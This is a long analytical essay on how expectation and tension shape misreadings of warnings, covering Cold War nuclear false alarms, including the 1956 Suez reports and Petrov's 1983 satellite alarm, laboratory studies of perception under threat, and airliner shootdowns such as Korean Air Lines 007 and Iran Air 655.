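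Some officers lacked the explanation that others in the same mountain had, and they turned to the Cold War to explain the interference. There is no sign that anyone misperceived the interference itself. According to Knipp and colleagues, radar operators in the Second World War had also misattributed interference from the sun.

Once officers attributed the radar problems to the sun, those problems were no longer evidence of an attack. But the radars, their main warning sensors, were still impaired, so officers could not rule one out. In a quiet week they could relax because they considered an attack very unlikely to begin with. In an acute crisis they would have considered one much more likely, and they might also have suspected that Moscow would take advantage of the impaired radars.

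The storm also made a wrong decision more dangerous. It disrupted the high-frequency radio that SAC used to reach its aircraft, so bombers that took off might have been hard to recall.

How close the bombers came to taking off is uncertain. Knipp and colleagues conclude that they stayed on the ground but were in position to go, relying on the memories of people involved and on online tributes to the forecasters' commander, who died in 2015. Several of the paper's authors were Air Force weather officers, and one had helped write the forecasters' first manual. About a third of the bomber force was on alert on any day at the height of the Cold War, so aircraft in position to take off are weak evidence of an emergency. The physics and the account of the forecasting service's later growth are solid, but the evidence for a near launch is weaker.

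### The Suez reports of November 1956

In the autumn of 1956 Washington had more reason to expect war. Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France followed, hoping to regain control of the Suez Canal. Soviet troops were crushing an uprising in Hungary at the same time. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, sent letters to London and Paris that hinted at rocket attacks.

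According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the American military headquarters in Europe received four reports that night which together looked like a Soviet offensive, and all of them turned out to be harmless.

| Report | Explanation in the usual story |
|---|---|
| Unidentified aircraft over Turkey, and the Turkish air force on alert | A flight of swans |
| 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria | A much smaller escort for the Syrian president, on his way home from Moscow |
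| A British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria | Mechanical trouble |
| The Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles, on the way to the Mediterranean | A scheduled exercise |

General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that these events might set off NATO's plan for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

If it happened this way, it would be a good example of how people in a crisis turn coincidences into a pattern. Suppose each report was five times as likely during a Soviet offensive as without one. Four independent reports would then multiply the odds of an offensive by 625. But with a war nearby, air forces were on edge and everybody was looking for Soviet moves, so all four reports might have come in whatever Moscow was planning. If so, they were very weak evidence of an offensive.

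The evidence for the story is poor. The Foundation gives no source for it, and in some retellings NORAD receives the reports, although NORAD did not exist until the following year.

The explanation given for the loss of the Canberra is wrong. Aerial Combat's *The shooting down of Whisky Hotel 799* (2016) describes how a Syrian Meteor fighter crippled the unarmed photographic aircraft with cannon fire, and how the navigator died. Historians usually date the loss to 6 November, the day after the story's events.

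Time's *The Middle East*, a news report from the period, explains the MiGs differently. It says the alarm faded within hours, when intelligence officers concluded that Egypt's President Nasser had flown his own Soviet-built aircraft to Damascus to save them from British and French attacks. It also places the alarm after Britain and France had agreed to a ceasefire, which again is too late for the night of 5 November.

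The timing of the remaining reports is no better. *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* (Maloney, 2026), a study by the historian Sean Maloney based on declassified intelligence and operational records, mentions no swans. Maloney found that the CIA's director told members of Congress on 9 November that Moscow was ready to make a show of force with ships from the Black Sea. The Turkish government denied that the Soviets had asked to send any through the Turkish Straits. The Turkish air force's alert appears in Eisenhower's intelligence briefing of 18 November, during a confrontation with Syria.

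Except for the swans, the events in the story have real counterparts, but those took place over about two weeks. It seems likely that someone's memory, or a series of retellings, combined them into one night, much as two separate alarms seem to have merged in the story of Brzezinski's phone call. A message log from the European headquarters could still prove this wrong.

A conversation between Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, provides better evidence of distortion. According to an American record of 7 November that Maloney quotes, Eden had said that two "unmistakably Russian" planes had attacked British air facilities. Maloney connects this with the Canberra and with a large unidentified jet over Cyprus. The CIA's bulletin that day carried a report that MiGs had shot down two Canberras, but the Syrians had shot down one, using a fighter that Britain had sold them.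 It was reasonable to suspect a MiG, because an Egyptian one had damaged another Canberra on 1 November, according to ACIG, a website on the history of air combat. If Eden was talking about the Canberra, his error was to claim certainty, though he also wanted American support, which gave him a motive to exaggerate the Soviet threat.

Eisenhower came to see a Soviet attack as more likely, but he remained reluctant to take the most provocative step. On 5 November he called the Soviet leaders "scared and furious" and compared their state of mind with Hitler's in his last days. When the Joint Chiefs recommended 13 measures to improve readiness, he approved all of them except moving SAC's refuelling aircraft to forward bases, which did not happen until the middle of the month.

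False reports alone could hardly have led to a nuclear strike, because civilian custodians from the Atomic Energy Commission still held the cores of most American bombs. Under a 1956 agreement, the military could obtain the cores without higher authority only after someone had declared an emergency, and the criteria for declaring one included a confirmed major attack.

Maloney's own argument shows that it is still tempting, seventy years later, to see patterns in these events. More than 20 Soviet bombers flew to the Arctic on 19 and 20 November, and 72 American B-47s set off for the north on 29 November. He treats the American operation as a response to the Soviet one, but he also records that the Air Force was asking for permission to cross Canada on 8 November, 11 days before the Soviet flight. He thinks it "beggars belief" that a Soviet colonel delayed Western military trains to Berlin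 on his own initiative. He may be right, but this is the kind of inference Jervis warned about, and Maloney found nothing in Khrushchev's memoirs to confirm that Moscow received the American message.

### Experiments on expectation and threat

Laboratory studies can separate effects that occur together in historical cases. The clearest demonstration of distorted perception is *On the Perception of Incongruity* (1949), in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed 28 students playing cards for a fraction of a second. Some cards had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades. The students needed 28 milliseconds on average to recognise a normal card and 114 to recognise a wrong one. At short exposures, many confidently mistook a wrong card for a normal one.

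Other experiments changed only how common the targets were. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) then put targets in 98 per cent of the images, and false alarms rose instead. When they varied the proportion gradually, people remained equally able to tell the two kinds of image apart but changed how much evidence they needed before reporting a target. Such a change is roughly correct under Bayes' rule and signal detection theory. The results suggest that officers who expect an attack will report more attacks even if their eyesight and judgement are as good as ever.

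*Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) tested the effect of threat on 36 police officers. The officers faced suspects on video who either fired a gun or surrendered. In one condition, a cannon could shoot small plastic bullets at the officers. It gave no information about who was armed, but it made a mistake more painful. With the cannon on, the officers shot more of the surrendering suspects. Their eye movements didn't change, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers had acted more on what they expected and less on what they saw.

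Time pressure makes such biases more harmful. In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), Keith Payne showed people a black or white face for 200 milliseconds, then a gun or a hand tool. When they could take their time, they recognised guns faster after a black face but rarely confused the objects. When they had half a second to answer, they mistook tools for guns more often after a black face than after a white one.

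The subjects in all of these experiments worked alone and decided in about a second or less, whereas officers at NORAD had several minutes and colleagues to consult. The direction of the effects probably carries over to a command post better than their size does. Payne's result is also a reason to value even a few extra minutes, since people who had time mostly corrected themselves.

### Reluctance to believe the worst

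Tension can also make people slower to accept a warning. In June 1941 Stalin dismissed repeated reports that Germany was about to invade. He expected Hitler to make demands first, suspected the British of trying to draw him into the war, and feared that Soviet preparations would provoke the attack.

People seem to demand more proof of bad news. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their own saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency. Students who believed the result was a bad sign took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test. Someone facing a report of nuclear attack could feel a very strong urge to check again, and that urge would usually be helpful.

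Jervis was sceptical of wishful thinking as a general explanation and thought expectations usually accounted for the same mistakes. Stalin's case fits either view, as does the American failure to foresee the attack on Egypt in 1956. According to the CIA's *The Musketeer's Cloak*, Britain, France and Israel hid their preparations by letting the Americans see "what they expected to see". Expectations can lead people to miss a real attack as easily as they can lead them to believe a false alarm.

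Disbelief may also reflect a correct judgement about the harm each mistake would do. If acting on a false alarm seems nine times worse than ignoring a real attack, the threshold for acting rises to a 90 per cent chance of attack, and an alarm that means a 33 per cent chance falls far short. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who reported a satellite warning as false in September 1983, may have felt something like this. A crisis can strengthen the reluctance to act, because any mistake is then more likely to be irreversible.

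It isn't clear whether tension makes people quicker or slower overall to act on an ambiguous warning, and it probably depends on their job. An officer whose worst failure would be leaving bombers on the ground has reason to act quickly, while a leader whose order can't be reversed has reason to wait. But the leader depends on reports from people who are trying to be quick, and an opponent will detect the bombers starting their engines long before it learns of the leader's doubts.

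## Airliners shot down by forces expecting an attack

An air defence crew that misreads a warning can kill hundreds of people within minutes, and this has happened several times. Later inquiries reconstructed what the crews had seen, said and believed.

### Korean Air Lines 007

Flight 007, a Boeing 747 with 269 people aboard, left Anchorage for Seoul on 31 August 1983 and soon began to drift north of its route. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) reported on the case in 1983 and investigated again after Russia handed over the flight recorders in January 1993.

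The autopilot could hold a compass heading or follow a route stored in the navigation system, but it would pick up the stored route only within 7.5 nautical miles of it. According to ICAO's findings, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew either left the autopilot holding a heading or switched it to the stored route when the aircraft was already too far away. They never noticed, and the aircraft flew on one heading for over five hours. It was 360 miles off course when a Soviet fighter shot it down, according to *Closing the File on Flight 007* (Sayle, 1993).

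An American RC-135, a four-engined reconnaissance aircraft, had been flying off the Kamchatka Peninsula that night, reportedly to watch for a Soviet missile test. Soviet radar crews knew such flights well and apparently took the airliner for one. That was a reasonable first guess, because no airliner was supposed to fly over Kamchatka. But RC-135s normally stayed off the coast, so a flight straight across the peninsula was unusual for a spy plane too.

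Soviet fighters tried for about half an hour to intercept the aircraft over Kamchatka and failed. It then crossed the Sea of Okhotsk towards Sakhalin island, where commanders had reason to fear another failure. That April, American naval aircraft had flown over Zeleny, a Soviet-held island in the Kurils, and Moscow had reportedly reprimanded air defence officers for not responding. In 1978 another Korean airliner had flown deep into Soviet territory before a fighter shot and damaged it, and it landed on a frozen lake.

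The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, fired two missiles and at least one hit. ICAO's *Summary of Findings and Conclusions* states that his ground controllers had told him to shoot down an aircraft they "assumed to be a United States RC-135". During the interception the airliner had climbed from 33,000 to 35,000 feet, as long-haul aircraft do once they have burned off fuel. The controllers had accurate data on the climb but mistook it for evasion.

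ICAO found that some doubt about the aircraft's identity apparently remained. In the transcripts Russia released, a general said they had to find out whether it was civilian. Anatoly Kornukov, the commander of a Sakhalin air base, dismissed the idea because the aircraft had flown over Kamchatka. Nobody called the aircraft on the international distress frequency. Controllers told Osipovich to flash his lights and fire his cannon to attract the crew's attention, but ICAO couldn't establish how near he was when he did so. He later said his shells were not tracers, so the crew would have had little chance of seeing them in the dark.

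Osipovich also said in interviews in the 1990s that he had seen two rows of windows and recognised the plane as a civilian type of Boeing. He said he hadn't told the controllers because they hadn't asked, and that he thought anyone could convert such an aircraft for spying. These are late recollections from a man who had spent years defending what he did. If they are accurate, the people giving the orders never received the best evidence against the RC-135 theory.

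The controllers stopped trying to identify the aircraft because it was about to leave Sakhalin. This was an odd reason to hurry, because although letting a spy plane escape would have embarrassed the commanders, the aircraft was becoming less of a threat as it left.

Russia did not fully accept ICAO's version. According to comments that appear to come from the Russian side, printed by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives under the heading "Probable cause", the crew may have followed the route on purpose, though the evidence doesn't prove it. The comments also say that Soviet forces took "all available measures" to identify the aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with the unused distress frequency. ICAO's governing council released the 1993 report without endorsing it, according to a British telegram, UKREP ICAO's *Fact Finding Investigation into Shooting Down of Korean Airlines Boeing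 747* (1993).

### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats near the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes after the cruiser opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai with about 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments by his superiors, who didn't agree on everything.

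The crew had many reasons to expect an air attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had mistakenly hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. In the last week of June 1988, Iran moved F-14 fighters to the airport at Bandar Abbas, which airliners also used. Intelligence reports warned that something unusual might happen over the 4 July holiday weekend.

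There were also reasons for doubt. Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, and there was no record of an F-14 bombing one. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf.

Aircraft carry transponders that reply to radio queries. Any aircraft may reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 replied only in Mode III. An operator on the Vincennes selected the flight on his display as it took off, but for almost 90 seconds he left his equipment listening for replies from around the airfield. The equipment picked up a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried the signal to the ship.

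The Aegis combat system, which combined the ship's radar data and helped control its weapons, never attached that code to the airliner. But the operator announced a possible F-14, and within about a minute somebody had labelled the track "F-14", without the word "possible", on the large display in front of the captain.

The captain, Will Rogers, had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because his crew had detected no fighter radar. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial air traffic, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Meanwhile, one of the ship's two guns had jammed, and the cruiser turned at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn was so sharp that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. The aircraft's pilots did not respond to repeated radio warnings, probably because they were busy talking to air traffic control and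 not listening on the emergency frequency.

Rogers received correct altitude figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, and he was apparently shouting by the end. But the Aegis tapes show it climbing through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Twenty to thirty seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, while it was still climbing, and killed everyone aboard.

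The large display couldn't show altitude, but the officer advising Rogers on air defence had the correct figure on a console in front of him and didn't check it. He told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable. He trusted his colleagues instead of a machine that was right, so automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too much, can't explain his mistake. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

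### Scenario fulfillment

Fogarty noticed that the crew's memories didn't match the tapes and asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who has settled on a story unconsciously changes new information to fit it. The petty officer was convinced that an Iranian fighter was attacking. An attacking fighter would descend and speed up, so he reported that the aircraft was doing both.

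The controllers on Sakhalin misinterpreted a real climb. The petty officer's error went beyond having a strong prior, because he apparently reported the opposite of what his own console showed.

Fogarty wrote only that this "may have played a major role", and his report also gives less dramatic explanations. The petty officer might have called out decreasing distances that others mistook for altitudes, or he might have confused the two numbers on his display.

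The timeline also suggests a mistake over track numbers. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, and the network linking the ships' radars changed this to 4131. Three minutes later a British ship on the network used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. The crew later reported that the "F-14" had been flying at 445 knots. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared a number on the network, but someone could still have looked up the airliner's old number.

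Some of the distortion may also have happened afterwards. Several men remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when the missiles launched. Fogarty traced one such memory to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the wreckage was falling into the sea.

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the country's top officer, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and that Rogers had only minutes to decide about something flying straight at him. Crowe had little incentive to find fault with the crew, but his argument fits the sequence of events, since Rogers had asked for permission to fire well before anyone reported a descent.

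The false story quickly became the official one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its normal air corridor, all of which was false.

### The Vincennes and the Sides

The American frigate Sides, about 18 miles to the east, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, saw that the plane was at about 11,000 feet, decided it was no threat, and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* places this only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

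Carlson seems to have stayed calmer because he decided that even an F-14 wouldn't be dangerous there, not because he recognised an airliner. According to Fogarty's timeline, he considered how near the aircraft would come to his ship, the lack of any radar signal, past Iranian behaviour, and the F-14's weakness against ships. Two of his sailors did conclude that it was an airliner, perhaps carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and said they had reported this, but the officer they named didn't remember hearing it.

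The comparison with the Sides shows that a competent crew could interpret the aircraft correctly at the time. It can't show that tension alone made the difference, because the Sides was not in the gun battle or in the aircraft's path, and its crew had not picked up the false military code. The captains may also have differed in temperament. Carlson wrote the following year that Rogers had been too aggressive. Fogarty found that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters during the fight with the boats, although its crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters.

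### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Boeing 737 a few minutes after it left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, to avenge the killing of General Qasem Soleimani, and its air defences were waiting for a counterattack. The government had left the airspace open to airliners.

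Iran denied responsibility for three days. Its civil aviation authority later reported that a crew had failed to realign a missile launcher's radar with north after moving it, leaving an error of 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city from the south-west. By this account, the operator had less than a minute to act. He tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message didn't get through, and he fired without permission.

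In 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence that senior officials had ordered the attack, but it criticised Iran for not explaining the decisions that had put a nervous crew beside a busy airport. The misaligned radar was a serious fault, but on an ordinary night the operator would have been less likely to mistake a strange track for a cruise missile, and his inability to reach anyone would have mattered less.

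### Recent cases

The cruiser Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea early on 22 December 2024. The jet was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, hours after the carrier's group launched its first strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. Both airmen ejected. A minute later the cruiser fired at a second jet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

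The Aegis system had the correct data in 1988, but on the Gettysburg the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft was failing, and the sailors on duty did not know it. The data link that shared aircraft positions had dropped out repeatedly, and the crew had reduced radar coverage while a helicopter landed. Some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored them or didn't hear.

The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was coordinating. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little training together and a "lack of forceful backup", meaning that people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) likewise describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

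In 1988 the Navy cleared everyone on the Vincennes of negligence. This time its investigators called the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent". They accepted that he had lost track of the situation partly for reasons beyond his control, but said he could have understood the equipment problems and allowed for them. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis, and an officer told reporters that the identification problem had affected other ships too.

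Three days after the Gettysburg fired, an Azerbaijan Airlines jet came under fire near Grozny during a Ukrainian drone attack and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. President Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that Russian air defence missiles had exploded close to the jet.

On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, Kuwait shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) notes that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter probably fired the shots. As of that month, investigators had not explained the cause, so it is too early to say whether this was a similar misreading.

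### What the cases have in common

| | Fault | Source of tension | Time available | Contrary evidence missed or set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight 007** | Crew's autopilot error | Spy flights, earlier intrusions | Over an hour and a half after the first interception attempts | Doubts at headquarters; the pilot's view of the aircraft, if he remembered it correctly |
| **Flight 655** | Military code matched to the wrong aircraft | Gun battle, the Stark, intelligence warnings | About four minutes | Recorded climb; an officer's "possible COMAIR" |
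| **Flight 752** | Misaligned radar | Expected American counterattack | Less than a minute, by Iran's account | Airport nearby, airspace open |
| **Gettysburg** | Failing identification equipment and data link | Houthi attack that night | Minutes at most | Jets returning to their carrier; calls to cease fire |

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet controllers had by far the most time and still didn't radio the airliner. Contrary evidence also sometimes reached the person in command. Someone on the Vincennes suggested aloud that the aircraft might be an airliner, and the captain heard it.

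These cases are weaker evidence than the nuclear false alarms of how often people make the wrong decision. They are famous because people died, and nobody has counted the times a crew held its fire. The day before the Vincennes fired, another American ship warned off an Iranian F-14 that seemed threatening, and that incident is recorded only as background in Fogarty's report.

These shootdowns also differ from nuclear false alarms in who could decide to fire. Rogers needed only a superior's agreement by radio, and by Iran's account the launcher's operator fired without waiting for approval. A strategic missile crew normally needed an order from the country's leadership. The harms differ as well, since a captain who waits too long may lose his ship, while a president who launches by mistake starts a nuclear war.

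But a president depends on people in Rogers's position, and the word "possible" may have dropped out of a report by the time it reaches the president. Rogers's regional commander agreed to the attack on an "F-14" because the Vincennes's crew had told him it was one, and he had no live radar data to check this against.

### Flight 007 and the politics of 1983

Relations between Washington and Moscow were already poor in August 1983, with new American missiles due in Western Europe that autumn. The loss of Flight 007 made relations much worse, partly because each government made claims that the other knew or believed to be false.

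The Soviet Union at first claimed that the intruder had flown away, and did not admit shooting it down until 6 September. It then insisted that the flight had been a spy mission. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders within two months, but the government kept them secret for nine years. The Moscow Times' *30 years after the cold war tragedy of flight 007* reports that President Reagan called the attack "an act of barbarism". American officials said that the Soviet pilot must have known his target was an airliner. They played recordings of him at the UN Security Council, and days later had to correct their transcript, which had left out his cannon fire. By then, American intelligence analysts had begun to suspect that the Soviet commanders had mistaken the aircraft for an RC-135.

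The Americans treated a blunder as murder, and the Soviet leaders treated a navigation error as a deliberate provocation. Both reactions fitted the tendency to see accidents as planned, which Jervis had described seven years earlier. It isn't clear how many people in Moscow believed the spy story and how many found it convenient.

The quarrel also closed off chances to talk. The governors of New York and New Jersey refused to let the Soviet foreign minister's plane land at their commercial airports, and he stayed away from that autumn's UN General Assembly. On 28 September the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, said recent events had dispelled any illusion that the Reagan administration might change for the better.

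This gave Soviet officers a new reason to assume the worst about American intentions, though it doesn't show that either government thought a nuclear attack was near. Two days before Andropov's statement, one of those officers had to decide whether a satellite report of incoming American missiles was real.

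## The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and within minutes they reported several more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Years later, journalists made him famous as the man who saved the world. He was right, and it took courage to say so, but it is much less certain that he prevented a war.

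### How the satellites looked for missiles

The satellite system was called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". American warning satellites looked down on the whole face of the Earth, so they had to pick out a burning missile against sunlit clouds and snow. Soviet designers tried to avoid that background by watching the American missile fields from the side. Forden explains that from a satellite high above northern Europe, the fields lay near the visible edge of the Earth, so once a missile had climbed five or ten miles, its hot exhaust would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds would travel a long, slanting path through the atmosphere, which would absorb much of it.

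Each satellite got this view from a stretched orbit that passed close to the Earth in the south and reached nearly a tenth of the way to the moon in the north. A satellite moves slowest at the far end of such an orbit, so it spent most of its time where it could see the missile fields. Several satellites took turns, and Podvig counts seven in working order in September 1983.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs how this arrangement probably failed. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one satellite. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields around Malmstrom in Montana and the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, lined up. Clouds above Malmstrom could then reflect far more sunlight than usual into the satellite's infrared sensor. High clouds would reflect even more into it, because there was less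 air above them to absorb the light. The designers had chosen the viewing angle to suppress reflected sunlight, but that night it had the opposite effect.

The three researchers called this a guess, but it fits what is known of the official inquiry, which reportedly found that the software had misprocessed a signal in difficult lighting. (One semi-official Russian history dates the alarm to July, which would rule out the equinox, but the date is probably a mistake.)

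A computer analysed the satellite data to determine whether they showed a launch. According to Podvig, the warning system graded its alarms by the size of the threat, with labels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". The designers were proud that a computer, not a person, made this assessment. Operators could also look at the picture from the sensors and use it to check the computer's assessment. They could not use it to check the satellite, because both the picture and the assessment depended on the light reaching the same spacecraft.

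### The night shift

The computer first reported one launch. Over the next few minutes it reported four more, presumably as sunlight reflected off other clouds, and the warning changed to "missile attack". The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes* instead gives five further launches, making six in all.

Petrov remembered shouting into an intercom to get his crew back into their seats. In an interview published in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper, he said his own legs had felt like cotton. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the operators watching the satellite picture could not see a missile, and Petrov reported to the command centre of the early-warning army that the alarm was false.

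The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says that Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, and Forden also writes that he refused to pass the alert on. This is probably wrong, because Podvig finds that the computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff in Moscow. Petrov's later account also suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information. He could still tell his superiors whether to believe the alarm.

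Able Archer, the NATO exercise that practised the release of nuclear weapons, took place in November, about six weeks after the alarm, though retellings also sometimes place the alarm during it. The exercise therefore can't have caused anything Petrov or his superiors did that night, although planning for it was already under way. The false alarm could in principle have made Soviet commanders more nervous about the exercise, or more sceptical of their own satellites by the time it began.

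### Why he thought the alarm was false

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was the small number of missiles. He had learned in training to expect a massive American strike, since a small one would leave Soviet forces able to hit back. People "don't start it with only five missiles", he said of nuclear war. The United States had about 1,000 Minuteman missiles at the time.

Bayes' rule shows how much this reason should lower the estimated chance of attack. In the hypothetical crisis discussed earlier, with a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a false alarm on one day in 500, an alarm meant a 33 per cent chance of attack. That assumed a real attack would almost always trigger such an alarm. If only one real attack in a hundred would appear on the screens as five missiles, the likelihood ratio is 0.01 ÷ 0.002, or 5, and the chance of attack is only about 0.5 per cent. Even with a prior ten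 times higher, it would be about 5 per cent.

This reasoning holds for a planned first strike, but less well for an accidental or unauthorised launch, which might well involve only a few missiles. If such a launch had happened, Petrov would have reported real missiles as a false alarm, though this might not have changed the Soviet response. Podvig writes that the leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, assuming it was an accident.

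Petrov was also lucky that few clouds reflected the sunlight. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. Even if he is wrong, Petrov would have lost his best argument for a false alarm, which was that a real attack would involve many more missiles than the system had reported.

His distrust of the equipment was reasonable too. The military had formally accepted Oko for service only in December 1982, and he knew that it produced false alarms. (How he would have judged the same alarm from a system with an excellent record is a separate problem.)

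The lack of confirmation is harder to assess. The empty picture from the satellite was useful evidence against the computer's conclusion. The lack of radar detections, which many accounts also mention, could hardly have helped Petrov in the first few minutes. A missile from Montana would need about half an hour to arrive, and the ground radars could give at most 15 minutes' warning, so they would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes whether or not the attack was real. Petrov once said that he had telephoned two minutes after the alarm, in which case the radars supported his judgement only after he had made it.

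Petrov said in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false. He credited his civilian training with helping him to question it, and said that his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have reported an attack if they had been on duty.

### Problems with Petrov's account

Most of what is known about Petrov's thinking comes from interviews he gave many years later. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by PIR Center, a Russian institute that studies nuclear policy, lists several inconsistencies in those interviews.

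Petrov's interviews differ on a point that matters for judging his reasons. In some he said that the operators' failure to see a missile had helped him decide, but in others he said he had been forbidden to use what they told him. Both could be true if he broke the rule, but he may also have later made his reasoning sound tidier. He also described a red button in the bunker, sealed under a metal cap and connected to nothing. Vasily Lata, a retired Russian lieutenant general, told PIR Center's author that no such button had ever existed there.

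Petrov also gave different explanations for leaving the army, including his wife's illness, a reprimand for failing to fill in the log, and investigators who wanted a scapegoat. PIR Center says the army discharged him for disclosing the incident without permission. That is hard to believe, since he left in 1984 and, by PIR Center's own account, the story first became public in 1993, when his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, told it in an interview. PIR Center's article is hostile to Petrov and the Western press, and it warrants as much caution as his interviews.

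None of this casts much doubt on the central facts. Votintsev independently confirmed the false alarm and praised what Petrov had done. The military leadership also thought the event serious enough to set up a commission that reported to the defence minister. The inconsistencies matter more for understanding what Petrov was thinking, because his own word is almost the only evidence of that.

### Whether his superiors would have believed the alarm

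Petrov prevented a nuclear war only if three things are true: his superiors would have believed the alarm if he had not called it false, Soviet leaders would then have decided to retaliate within minutes, and Soviet policy would have allowed them to launch on warning.

Bruce Blair, a critic of keeping nuclear forces on high alert, thought Soviet leaders would probably have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. In his view, relations with the United States had become so bad that the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was ready to respond very quickly. He called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war.

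Petrov also thought his word would have been decisive. He told the BBC that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". He was well placed to know how much his immediate superiors relied on him, but he couldn't know what the General Staff would have done.

At least three higher command centres had to assess the alarm: those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Podvig writes that satellite alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, so its officers had experience dismissing them. He found no evidence that anyone at these centres was preparing to treat this one as real.

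Earlier Soviet false alarms give some support to his view. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran his main computer in training mode to impress a visiting Communist Party official, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm went to every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land. In March 1979 the system processed the stored path of an American missile, kept for calibration, as if it were real. Neither alarm set the retaliation procedure in motion. The 1978 case is less reassuring about speed, because the officers needed most of the available time to stop an alarm that one of their own commanders had caused.

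In the mid-1970s, a malfunction automatically ordered about 30 Rocket Forces command centres to go on combat alert. Officers at all but one recognised the order as an error and did not follow it. Soviet officers seem to have been used to doubting automated systems.

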